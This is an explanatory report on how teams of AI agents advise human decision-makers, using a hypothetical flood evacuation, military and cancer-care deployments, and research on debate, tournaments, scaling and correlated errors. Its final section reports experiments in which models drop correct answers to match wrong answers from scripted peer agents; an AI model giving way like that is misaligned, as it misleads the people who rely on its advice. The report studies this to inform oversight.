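# Human oversight of AI agent teams that support decisions

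## What an AI agent team that advises a decision-maker is

An AI agent team is a group of programs that divide a task and exchange results to produce a single output. Each program runs on a language model, which is software that can read and write ordinary language and follow instructions after being trained on very large amounts of text. Some teams write code or carry out transactions, while others advise a person who has the authority to decide. Armed forces, cyber-defence units and hospitals have begun to use or test advisory teams, largely because their decision-makers now receive more information than anyone can read in time.

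Human organisations have long divided the reading when there is too much for one person. According to *The Machine Staff*, a War on the Rocks commentary on AI in military headquarters, a commander has a staff because nobody can absorb shifting intelligence, the state of friendly forces, the terrain and the supply situation all at once. Each section of the staff handles part of the information and passes a judgement upward. An agent team keeps that arrangement but uses programs in some of the staff roles.

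### Agents, teams and orchestrators

An agent is a program built on a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools. Tools are anything outside the model that the program can operate, such as a search engine, a database or an email account. For example, an agent asked which roads out of a town will stay open tonight might query the highways database, find that one entry is nine hours old, and look for a newer report before writing its answer. A chatbot that drafts an evacuation notice when someone asks for one is not an agent in this sense.

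Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) defines agents as language models using tools in a loop. The model chooses a step, a tool returns a result, and the model uses the result to choose the next step, until it judges that the task is done. Nobody writes out the steps beforehand. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), Australia's cyber agency and five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom list an agent's usual parts as the model, its tools, outside sources of data, a memory and a workflow for planning. They add that some systems start more agents on their own to handle parts of a task.

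An agent team is two or more agents that exchange work or messages to produce one result. Most teams have an orchestrator, which divides the task among the other agents and combines what they return. In Anthropic's research product, the orchestrator plans the search and starts several subagents. Each subagent researches a different part of the question and sends back a summary of its findings. The orchestrator either orders more searching or moves on to the final answer. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) sketch a military version as an illustration. One subagent models supply, another models strike options, and a third works out what intelligence to collect. The orchestrator merges their work into campaign plans.

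Such a team provides decision support, meaning information, options or recommendations for a person who has the authority to decide. The most developed support it can offer is a course of action (a military term, shortened to COA), which is one complete option for what to do, as the decision-maker sees it. For example, "The river may flood" is information, while "Evacuate the riverside streets over the bridge to the school, starting now" is a course of action because the person in charge could approve it and people would know what to do.

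### A flood, six agents and a duty officer

In a hypothetical example, a county emergency centre is on watch during a night of heavy rain. One duty officer has the authority to order evacuations, and six AI agents work for her.

- The river agent reads the upstream gauges and the rainfall forecast and estimates when the water will reach each district.
- The road agent reads closure reports and traffic data and works out which routes will stay open, and until when.
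- The shelter agent counts free beds in schools and halls.
- The planner turns their findings into courses of action.
- The critic looks for faults in the planner's drafts and in the findings underneath them.
- The orchestrator assigns the work, combines the results and sends the officer one recommendation with its reasons.

At 02:10 the water level at an upstream gauge jumps. The river agent estimates that by 05:00 water will cover the bridge road, the only way out of a district called Eastbank. The road agent estimates that clearing the district will take two hours, and the shelter agent reports 700 free beds for the district's 600 residents. The planner drafts two courses of action: evacuate all of Eastbank now, or evacuate only the lowest streets and wait for the next gauge reading. The critic points out that the bed count is from the previous evening, so the shelter agent checks again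 and reports 640, which is still enough. At 02:16 the orchestrator recommends the full evacuation. The duty officer has until 03:00 to decide, because a later order would leave people on the bridge road when the water arrives.

### Advice, approval and action

The 02:16 message is advice. The officer's decision to issue the order, say at 02:30, is approval. The action is the alerts sent to phones, the police knocking on doors and the buses crossing the bridge.

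People can easily mistake a claim about one of these for a claim about another. A fast recommendation does not guarantee a fast evacuation, since the buses drive no faster than before. A correct recommendation is not evidence that the officer examined it. Her signature proves that someone approved the order, but not that she could have spotted a mistake in it.

The software itself does not fix the boundary between advising and acting. If the county connected the orchestrator to the phone-alert system, the same six agents running on the same models could send the evacuation order themselves. The team is advisory because it lacks that permission, or because the permission takes effect only once the officer approves. The agencies behind the Australian Signals Directorate guidance treat permissions in just this way, as the thing that directly determines how much risk an agent can introduce. (How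 far a person "in the loop" differs from one "on the loop" is a question about the same boundary, and it needs its own treatment.)

Advice can also settle part of a decision before anyone approves it. An agent that picks its own sources determines what information the commander has to reason with. Richard and colleagues count this as a shift in who decides what, often one that the organisation never explicitly chose to make. If the river agent reads two gauges and skips a third, the duty officer decides without the third reading and may never learn that the agent chose which gauges to read.

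### The decision cycle and tempo

Decisions like hers run in a cycle. People gather information, interpret it, decide and act, then gather information again because the action has changed the situation. The American strategist John Boyd called his version the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) and argued that the side that cycles faster gains an advantage. NATO has its own version, and in 2000 automation researchers divided the work machines can take over into nearly the same four functions.

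Richard and colleagues compare these models and point out that Boyd's and NATO's cycles describe the path of a single decision-making entity and leave out the boundaries of authority. That is a serious omission for an agent team, because "decide" combines the job of drafting and comparing options with the job of choosing one and answering for it. The flood team does the first job, and the duty officer does the second.

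Tempo is how often people have to make decisions and how long they have for each. Agents speed up gathering and interpreting information and drafting. Anthropic reports that its engineers cut research time in its own product by up to 90 percent on complex queries by letting the orchestrator start three to five subagents at once and each subagent use several tools at once. The orchestrator still had to wait for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search could delay the whole team.

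War on the Rocks recounts a 2025 comparison of AI and human planners drafting options at Nellis Air Force Base. An AI system built courses of action in less than a minute, and they scored 97 percent for viability, meaning roughly whether the plan could work given limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force. Human planners took about 19 minutes and scored 48 percent. But the trial was a two-week sprint, and the winning tool's vendor had cleaned and translated the data before the software received the problem. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. The one-minute figure therefore excludes the time people spent preparing the data beforehand and checking the plans afterward.

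Announcements tend to quote only the time the software takes. The Army Research Laboratory tried out an experimental planning tool named COA-GPT at Fort Irwin in July 2026. Its *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes the goal as cutting planning from days or hours to seconds. This goal covers only the software's share of planning, and the laboratory still calls the tool a testbed.

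Approval does not speed up similarly, because people still read and think at about the same pace. The time needed to act varies. Buses still take two hours, but in a computer network the action is itself software and may take seconds, which makes the person the slowest part of the cycle.

Faster advice can help or hurt the person who has to approve it, depending on how the organization uses the time saved. Suppose that a human staff working the phones would have needed 40 minutes to produce what the six agents produced in six minutes. The duty officer would then have seen the recommendation at 02:50, with ten minutes to spare. With the agents she has 44 minutes, and she can spend some of them ringing the school to ask about the beds. If the county instead has the team issue a new recommendation every six minutes for each of four districts, she receives forty an hour and has a minute and a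 half for each, if she does nothing else.

### Teams in use and on trial

In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The department is developing it with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and the southern part of the Americas. The department says that Agent Network does not select or strike targets on its own and that commanders stay in charge of every decision. That statement covers approval and action, but includes no measure of how good the options are or how closely a commander examines them. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reported continuing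 concerns about the governance of such agents.

Some headquarters use AI but don't ask it for options. The 3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team of the US Army's 101st Airborne Division spent a year bringing AI into every staff section, and staff members built their own bots. The intelligence bot processed about 25,000 battlefield reports, DefenseScoop reported. Yet the brigade's commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, kept AI out of course-of-action development because, he told reporters, language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space", a remark also reported in Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026). He also kept for himself the commander's intent, the leader's statement of what a mission is for. His experience seems to conflict with the Nellis score. The two may be compatible, since the Nellis vendor had first turned the problem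 into tidy data, while Bell's staff had fed military doctrine to language models. Nobody has run the same planning problem through both approaches.

In cyber defence, US Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington in April 2026 to build agents for the jobs its people do, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. By August the command had 17 agentic elements searching the US military's network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to 'hunt'* (2026). The commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said at the time that humans were responsible for all risk. In October he described a complete protection team mapped out as agents, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He said people were checking the agents' work daily while the command decided what the agents could do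 alone.

Eubank also said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). The claim rests on the commander's word. He calls all of this work "human-in-the-loop", but his remarks could describe either approval before each step or a daily check of finished work, which is a looser arrangement. These agents are also closer to action than the flood team, because the command has given some of them red-team roles, in which they play the attacker to test its defences.

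The civilian example is TrustedMDT, a team of AI agents that the University of Oxford announced in December 2025. It was built for the meetings at which radiologists, pathologists, surgeons and oncologists agree on a cancer patient's treatment. The University of Oxford's *Oxford-built multi-agent assistant for cancer care to be piloted* (2025) explains that the team was built because these meetings often have less than two minutes of discussion per patient, and gaps in the information postpone 7 percent of cases. One agent summarises the patient's records, another works out the stage of the cancer under international standards, and a third drafts a treatment plan in line with professional guidelines. Each has subagents, and a Microsoft orchestrator connects the team to the software in which the meetings already take place.

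The clinicians make the decisions. Oxford has approval to compare the system's output with expert decisions on anonymous cases and then to try the system in simulated meetings. The university says further studies are needed before the system can be considered safe enough for clinical practice.

Targeting, network defence and cancer treatment fall well outside the cyber agencies' guidance of May 2026, which advises organisations to give agents only low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. The US National Security Agency, which co-wrote the guidance, belongs to the department that launched Agent Network a month later.

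The institutions in all three fields give the same assurance that a person decides. How much that assurance is worth to a commander, an oncologist or the duty officer at 02:16 depends on how good the advice is, what the person can do about it, and how both change when there is less time.

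## How a team of agents divides, criticises and improves its work

An agent team uses more computing than a single agent, which its designers accept because they expect better answers. The team can use the extra computing to divide the question, answer it several times, debate the answers, criticise a draft, or compare drafts in a tournament. None of these methods reliably improves the answers. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams the same tasks and tried to give them the same amount of computing. The teams did 0.3 percent worse on average, with some very large gains and some very large losses.

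### Dividing, repeating and debating

An orchestrator that splits a task among agents and merges their results works well for questions whose parts do not depend on each other. In the flood example, the shelter agent can count beds without knowing when the river will rise. The merge needs care because findings can conflict. For example, the road agent might report that the bridge will stay open until 05:30 while the river agent expects water on it by 05:00. If the orchestrator pastes both findings into one message, the duty officer has to spot the conflict.

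A team can also have several agents answer the whole question without seeing one another's work, then take the most common answer. (Researchers call this self-consistency when one model answers repeatedly.) Voting removes mistakes that vary between attempts, but not mistakes that every attempt shares. It also requires answers similar enough to be counted together. Agents can vote on "evacuate" or "wait", but three agents asked for an evacuation plan will write three different plans, and the team needs another way to pick the best one.

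In a debate, the agents answer separately, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise. After a few rounds they vote, or one agent summarises their final answers. Yilun Du and colleagues drew attention to the method in 2023 by reporting that it made language models more factual and better at reasoning. Later that year, Andries Smit and colleagues found that debate did not reliably beat self-consistency and other single-agent methods, and that its results varied greatly with the task and settings.

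Early tests of agent teams mainly used questions that a model can answer in one go, where a vote or a debate can cancel out a stray mistake. Researchers have since moved to tasks that take many steps and require looking things up along the way, where an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Kim and colleagues had three agents debate for three rounds on such tasks. Compared with a single agent, the debaters did 74.5 percent better at financial analysis and 41.5 percent worse at a planning game. Designers have also built debate into larger systems, where agents argue over which of two proposals is better.

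### Critics

The critic may be a separate agent, as in the flood team, or the orchestrator may check the work before merging it. Either can catch bad arithmetic or a step that does not follow by reading closely, but neither can tell that a bed count is out of date without seeing when the count was taken.

Web search made the reviewing agent in Google's Co-Scientist, a team of agents that proposes hypotheses for scientists to test, better at judging novelty in a test. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, gave the agent ideas that other scientists had already published, so a good reviewer should have rated them as not new. The agent gave them an average novelty score of 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it, using the same model both times.

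Access to sources helped the reviewer much less when it had to judge whether an answer was right. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, web search raised the reviewer's AUC from 0.643 to 0.651. AUC is the probability that the reviewer scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, and guessing would give 0.5. The reviewer ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an old model, and a current one would presumably do better. Even so, a critic's approval is weak evidence that a draft is correct unless someone has measured how well the critic judges that kind of question.

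### Google's tournament

Co-Scientist takes a research goal that a scientist has written in ordinary language and returns a ranked list of hypotheses. *Nature* published the work in May 2026, according to Tech Times' *Gemini for Science Launches With Peer-Reviewed Benchmarks* (2026). A Supervisor agent acts as the orchestrator and keeps the following cycle running:

1. A Generation agent searches the literature and writes a first set of hypotheses, some of them by simulating a debate among experts.
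2. A Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis, first quickly, to discard the obviously flawed ones, and then with web searches.
3. A Ranking agent holds matches between pairs of hypotheses and updates their ratings. Leading hypotheses meet in a debate of several turns, while weaker ones get a single comparison.
4. An Evolution agent writes new hypotheses based on the leaders. It may combine the best parts of several, simplify one, or do more reading to fill a gap in the reasoning.
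5. A Meta-review agent summarises the faults that keep coming up, and the system adds that summary to the other agents' instructions for the next round.

Each rewritten hypothesis enters the tournament alongside the original as a new competitor with a rating of 1200, and it has to win its own matches. If the rewrite is worse, it loses and the original keeps its place.

The ratings are based on the Elo system, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess players. In the standard chess version, when a newcomer with rating N meets an opponent with rating M, the newcomer's expected chance of winning is

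E = 1 / (1 + 10^((M − N) / 400))

After the match the newcomer's rating becomes

N + K × (S − E)

where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K is a constant that limits how far one match can move a rating. Suppose that K is 32, a common value in chess, and that a new hypothesis at 1200 meets one at 1400. The exponent is 200/400, or 0.5, and 10 to the power 0.5 is 3.16, so E is 1/4.16, or 0.24. If the newcomer wins, it gains 32 × 0.76, about 24 points, and moves to 1224, while its opponent drops to 1376. If it loses, it drops only 8 points. A good newcomer therefore climbs quickly, and losing to a favourite costs it little.

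Gottweis and colleagues tracked these ratings across 203 research goals and found that the best hypotheses kept improving as the system ran, with no sign of levelling off. But Google's own Gemini agents judged the matches, so a rising rating means that later hypotheses beat earlier ones in Gemini's judgement. The researchers caution that the ratings are not based on independent ground truth.

Human experts rated Co-Scientist more modestly. They ranked its output against that of three ordinary models on 11 research goals, without knowing which system had written what. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36 on a scale from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Random rankings would be expected to give each system an average of 2.5.

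The laboratory results are stronger evidence that the system can produce useful advice, though people helped choose which suggestions to test. Oncologists picked five drugs from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked suggestions for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Three inhibited cancer cells in the dish. Writing the goal took an expert less than an hour, and the final review took about three hours. A scientist choosing experiments has time for that, but the duty officer in the flood example has 44 minutes.

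The non-profit FutureHouse published a paper on Robin, its own team of agents, in *Nature* the same week, according to laSexta's *Los asistentes de IA podrían acelerar el descubrimiento científico, según dos estudios*. Robin also analyses the data from the experiments it suggests and uses the results to revise its hypotheses.

### The flood team's six minutes

The recommendation that reached the duty officer at 02:16 could have gone through all of these methods. At 02:10 the orchestrator briefs the river, road and shelter agents, and each spends two minutes on its own search. At 02:12 the orchestrator merges their findings into a one-page summary and has the planner answer three times without seeing its other attempts. Two attempts propose evacuating all of Eastbank now, and the third proposes clearing only the lowest streets and waiting for the next gauge reading, due at 03:00. The orchestrator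 keeps both proposals and records the two-to-one vote.

Two copies of the planner then debate. The copy in favour of waiting argues that moving 600 people at night for a flood that never comes would make them slower to obey the next order. The other copy replies that an order at 03:00 would put the last bus on the bridge just as the water arrives. Meanwhile the critic reads the sources behind the summary and finds that the bed count is out of date.

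Both proposals enter a tournament with a rating of 1200, and the orchestrator judges. The full evacuation wins. Because the ratings were equal, each proposal had an expected score of 0.5, so with K at 32 the full evacuation rises to 1216 and the partial one drops to 1184. The planner then writes a new version of the full evacuation that sends the first buses to the lowest streets. This version enters at 1200 and beats the original, which moves it to about 1217 and the original to 1199. At 02:16 the orchestrator sends the new version to the officer.

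After two matches the winner leads by about 17 points, which under the formula gives it a 53 percent chance of winning a rematch. That number would be no use to the officer. She would learn more from the argument for waiting, the split vote and the corrected bed count, but an orchestrator writing a short message might leave them out.

### Who sends messages to whom

Kim and colleagues sort agent teams by which agents can communicate with which:

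- In an **independent** team the agents never communicate. A final step collects their answers. Kim and colleagues used three agents and pasted their answers together, with no vote and no comparison.
- In a **centralised** team each agent communicates only with the orchestrator, which hands out the work and checks what comes back. The flood team mostly works this way. The experiment used three agents and an orchestrator, for up to five rounds.
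- In a **decentralised** team every agent can message every other, and the agents reach an answer by debate. The experiment used three agents and three rounds.
- A **hybrid** team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents send some messages directly to one another. The flood team would be hybrid if the river agent could warn the road agent about the bridge without going through the orchestrator.

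The researchers tested these four arrangements and a single agent on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, using six benchmarks (sets of test tasks). Anthropic withdrew one model before the last two benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark. Within each benchmark, every combination had the same prompts and tools. The researchers also matched computing use at an average of 4,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) per attempt. The single agent got more rounds of reasoning to compensate for working alone.

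The table gives a single agent's average score on each benchmark and the change, relative to that score, for the best and worst team arrangements.

| Benchmark | Task | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding facts across websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
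| Workbench | Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| PlanCraft | Planning steps in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

These are relative changes. The 80.8 percent gain in finance is a rise in score from 34.9 percent to 63.1 percent, and the 70.0 percent loss is a fall from 56.8 percent to 17.0 percent. The bug-fixing and command-line results are the least certain because the researchers used only 20 tasks from each benchmark.

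The researchers read records of the runs to see why the results for finance and planning differed so much. In finance, one agent could study regulation and news, another company filings and a third the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. A single agent worked through the same sources in sequence and covered less of each. In PlanCraft, a single agent making a diorite wall looked up the recipe, moved the stone and crafted the wall. The centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and only the third agent's work was necessary.

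Preparing a course of action involves both kinds of work. Reading gauges, checking roads and counting beds resembles the financial analysis. Working out the order in which buses cross a single bridge resembles PlanCraft, since each step depends on the one before. On this evidence, the flood team should divide the gauge, road and bed checks among several agents and give the bus order to one agent. However, the six benchmarks measured only how often the software finished the task, not how well it advised a person.

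Coordination also takes extra turns and tokens. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, an independent team 11.4, a decentralised team 26.1, a centralised team 27.7 and a hybrid team 44.3. Six agents would need about 69 turns, according to the curve that Kim and colleagues fitted to these counts. Over all six benchmarks, centralised teams succeeded almost exactly as often as single agents (46.3 against 46.6 percent), but had only about a third as many successes per thousand tokens, so the matched budget evidently did not cover all the tokens the teams used.

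### What "error amplification" measures

The best-known figures from the study are that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times, compared with a single agent. These are estimates of the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, not counts of wrong answers. Kim and colleagues derived them by analysing the tokens in the record of each run.

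Wrong answers increased far less than seventeenfold. Independent teams failed on 63.0 percent of tasks and single agents on 53.4 percent, a ratio of 1.18. Kim and colleagues put the ratio at about 1.1 to 1.3.

The 17.2 is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. Independent teams have the highest error amplification, yet when the researchers sorted errors by type, they recorded no coordination failures in these teams, since agents that never communicate cannot misunderstand each other. Error amplification also had no significant effect of its own on performance once the statistical model included the other measures of coordination.

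The ranking is easier to believe than the numbers because an orchestrator that compares findings before merging them has a chance to stop mistakes that would get through if the answers were only pasted together. Kim and colleagues found that factual errors fell by 22.7 percent on average in teams whose agents checked one another's work and rose by 4.6 percent in independent teams. We can conclude little about voting from this result, because the independent teams never voted.

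### The 45 percent threshold

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents bring little or no gain once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 percent of tasks. The figure comes from a regression, a statistical model that predicts the score from the capability of the language model, the number of tools, the number of agents, measures of coordination, and how well a single agent does. Leaving smaller terms aside, the effect of adding agents in that regression is proportional to

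0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score on a standardised scale. The expression reaches zero at P = 0.17, which is about 45 percent on the original scale. Above that point the formula predicts that more agents make the result worse.

The threshold is imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the crossing point could lie some way to either side. The 0.236 also stops being statistically significant (its p-value rises from 0.004 to 0.105) once the analysis accounts for the data coming from only six benchmarks. Kim and colleagues still call the threshold their best-supported finding, because the coefficient for the single agent's score remains significant after the same adjustment. But that coefficient only means that teams tend to do well on tasks that one agent does well.

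Better evidence for the threshold is that it held in 94 percent of the 16 pairings of a model with either SWE-bench Verified or Terminal-Bench. Some individual results still differ from the averages in the table. One agent scored 62.9 percent on Workbench, and debate still improved the result slightly. On Terminal-Bench, one agent scored only 34.4 percent, but no arrangement helped much.

The full regression accounted for about 37 percent of the variation in scores for combinations that the researchers had left out of the fitting (a cross-validated R squared of 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the model's capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches 0.360, so the coordination measures together add almost nothing to the prediction.

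The regression is better at choosing between arrangements. It identified the best one for 87 percent of the left-out combinations, compared with 20 percent expected from guessing. A hospital or headquarters could reasonably use it to choose an arrangement for a task much like those in the study, but not to forecast how often the team will be right.

### What goes missing between agents

A single agent keeps what it has read in one running record until the record exceeds the amount of text the model can take in. In a team, each agent reads its own sources and passes on a summary, so the orchestrator reasons from the summaries. Suppose the river agent notices that one of the upstream gauges has been erratic since Tuesday but reports only "water on the bridge by 05:00". The planner has no reason to doubt the time. The river agent left out a detail that did not affect its own task, and it could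 not have known that the planner was about to build a timetable with no slack.

Longer messages would preserve more, but each agent would then use more of its budget to read them. Kim and colleagues see this as unavoidable when agents work in teams. However, single agents also lose track of things in a long task. In the experiment, errors from forgetting an established fact ran between 15.8 and 25.2 percent for single agents. Centralised teams reduced this to 8.3 percent, while the figure for independent teams was 24.1 percent. An orchestrator that reads all the summaries together can notice what one agent forgot, even though it never sees what the summaries left out.

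In 2025, Mert Cemri and colleagues developed the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), a general list of 14 types of failure in three groups. The flood team could run into failures from all three.

- **Specification failures** come from how people or the orchestrator set up the work. The orchestrator asks the shelter agent for "capacity" and gets the total number of beds, including the ones with people in them.
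- **Inter-agent misalignment** covers agents that misunderstand one another or work at cross purposes. The river agent gives 05:00 as the earliest time the water could arrive, and the planner treats it as the most likely time.
- **Verification failures** happen when nobody checks the result or the check misses the point. The critic confirms that 700 beds are enough for 600 people and never asks how old the count is.

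A stronger model might catch the second and third mistakes, but it would still miss the first, because the brief specified the wrong task and the shelter agent carried it out correctly.

Kim and colleagues started from the MAST groups for their own count of errors. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and clashes over who does what, made up 1.8 percent in centralised teams, 3.2 percent in decentralised teams and 12.4 percent in hybrid teams, which had the most ways to communicate.

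### Newer models, and speed

The main experiment used models from 2025 and earlier. Kim and colleagues then tested three newer ones on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp-Plus. Working alone, GPT-5.2 scored 45 percent, Gemini 3 Pro 36 percent and Gemini 3 Flash 34 percent. The best team for each model scored between 48 and 50 percent. In relative terms, teamwork raised GPT-5.2's score by 6.7 percent and the two Gemini models' scores by about 40 percent, which fits the claim that a strong single agent has less to gain.

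Other predictions failed. The regression predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three models, but it was best for none. With both Gemini models, independent teams beat the single agent, although they had done badly on this benchmark before. The same researchers ran the check, and it covered only one of the six benchmarks, so it falls short of an independent replication.

A separate group tested new models on a different question, which was how much time a team saves. Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, gave teams of one to five agents a set of 20 small programming jobs, using GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. In one version nearly all the jobs were independent, in another half of them formed a chain in which each job needed the one before, and in a third most of them depended on one another. The researchers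 compared the results with Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering for the most time that extra processors can save:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Here p is the share of the work that can run in parallel and s is the number of processors, in this case agents. With five agents, the speed-up limit is about 3.6 times when p is 0.9, 1.7 times when p is 0.5 and 1.2 times when p is 0.2. The teams also gained most on the independent jobs, where the typical speed-up was about 2.2 times, and almost nothing on the most interdependent ones. Even on the independent jobs, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell well short of the limit, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came close to it. The researchers had assigned the jobs in advance, so these speed-ups leave out the time agents would need to decide who does what.

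The same formula applies to the flood team. Its three searches take two minutes each and can run at the same time, but the four minutes of drafting, debating, criticising and ranking mostly have to happen in order. One agent would need ten minutes, and the team needs six. If the county added enough search agents to make the searching almost instant, the team would still need about four minutes, and the duty officer would have 46 minutes to decide instead of 44.

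## When agreement among agents is evidence

The duty officer has 44 minutes to decide, and the message she receives may contain little more than a recommendation and the words "all agents agree". That agreement is good evidence if the agents could have made mistakes independently. If they all read the same faulty gauge, or most of them copied the first answer, their agreement adds almost nothing to a single agent's answer.

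### Condorcet's jury theorem

The French mathematician Condorcet worked out in 1785 how far a majority can be trusted. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists his assumptions. An odd number of voters choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Every voter has the same probability p of choosing correctly, p is greater than one half, and the voters choose independently. The probability that the majority is right is then

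P = the sum, for k from (N + 1)/2 to N, of C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

where N is the number of voters and C(N, k) is the number of ways to pick k of them. With three or more voters, P is greater than p, and it approaches 1 as N grows. If p is below one half, the same formula makes a larger panel more likely to be wrong.

Independence means that when one voter gets a question wrong, the others are no more likely than usual to get it wrong. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, point out that the theorem does not need voters of equal accuracy. Its conclusion is much harder to preserve without independence.

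### Five agents and one question

Suppose the county asks five agents whether water will cover the bridge road by 05:00, and each agent is right 80 percent of the time on questions like this. If they are independent, the majority can be right in three ways:

- All five are right: 0.8^5 = 0.3277
- Exactly four are right: 5 × 0.8^4 × 0.2 = 0.4096
- Exactly three are right: 10 × 0.8^3 × 0.2^2 = 0.2048

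These add up to 0.942. The five agents are unanimously right with probability 0.3277 and unanimously wrong with probability 0.2^5, or 0.0003. So a unanimous answer is right 0.3277 / (0.3277 + 0.0003) = 99.9 percent of the time.

Now suppose that on half of the questions all five agents always give the same answer, which is right 80 percent of the time. On the other half they answer independently, as before. Each agent alone is still right 80 percent of the time.

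- Majority right: 0.5 × 0.942 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.871
- All five right: 0.5 × 0.3277 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5638
- All five wrong: 0.5 × 0.0003 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1002
- Unanimous answer right: 0.5638 / (0.5638 + 0.1002) = 0.849

| | Always independent | Shared draw half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Majority is right | 94.2% | 87.1% |
| All five agree | 32.8% | 66.4% |
| Right when all five agree | 99.9% | 84.9% |
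| Right when four agree and one dissents | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The officer sees unanimity twice as often in the second case, but there it is barely better than asking one agent. The four-to-one vote in the last row can only happen in this example on questions where the agents were independent, so a single dissenter is a sign that the other four were not just repeating one answer. Real agents share some of their errors in less regular ways, but Sasahara and colleagues cite earlier work on the same effect, called the "paradox of unanimity", in which overwhelming agreement can be less reassuring once shared failure is possible.

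Disagreement is normal even among accurate advisers. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is right more than 99.999 percent of the time, but at least two advisers dissent on about 61 percent of questions. A team whose members rarely disagree is therefore either answering easy questions or making the same errors.

### How often models make the same mistake

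Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions, pairs did so 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had guessed among the wrong answers. Across 349 models on another set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A team of more accurate models should make fewer mistakes, but all its members may share a larger proportion of those that remain.

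Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, turned the overlap into a number of independent votes. He gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was whatever most of 100 human annotators had chosen. He then used a formula from survey statistics:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

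Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With nine judges and r = 0.391, the result is 2.18. At that correlation no number of judges would be worth more than 1/0.391, or about 2.6, independent votes. (The five agents with a shared draw have r = 0.5 and are worth 1.7.)

The majority vote of the nine models was right 72.0 percent of the time, almost the same as the best single model at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimated that a majority of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94 percent of the time. The nine models were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9 percent of those, while independent judges would have been right on about 99.99 percent. His benchmark is difficult to use for this purpose because annotators often disagree about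 such sentences, and a model's "error" may be a defensible reading. But even on the pairs where at least 80 percent of the annotators agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

Other tests found the same pattern on questions closer to those a decision-maker faces. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. On 98.4 percent of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but the majority answer scored only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) covers forecasting, the river agent's task. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

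### Agents that give way to one another

Discussion can remove whatever independence the agents started with. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested four fairly small open-weight models on factual questions that each model had already answered correctly on its own. Three scripted peers then gave the same wrong answer, and the model answered again. One model switched to the peers' answer 8 percent of the time, two others 25 and 39 percent, and the fourth 90 percent. A single peer rarely changed any model's answer. When the researchers hid the model's own earlier answer from it, the lowest rate rose from 8 to 89 percent.

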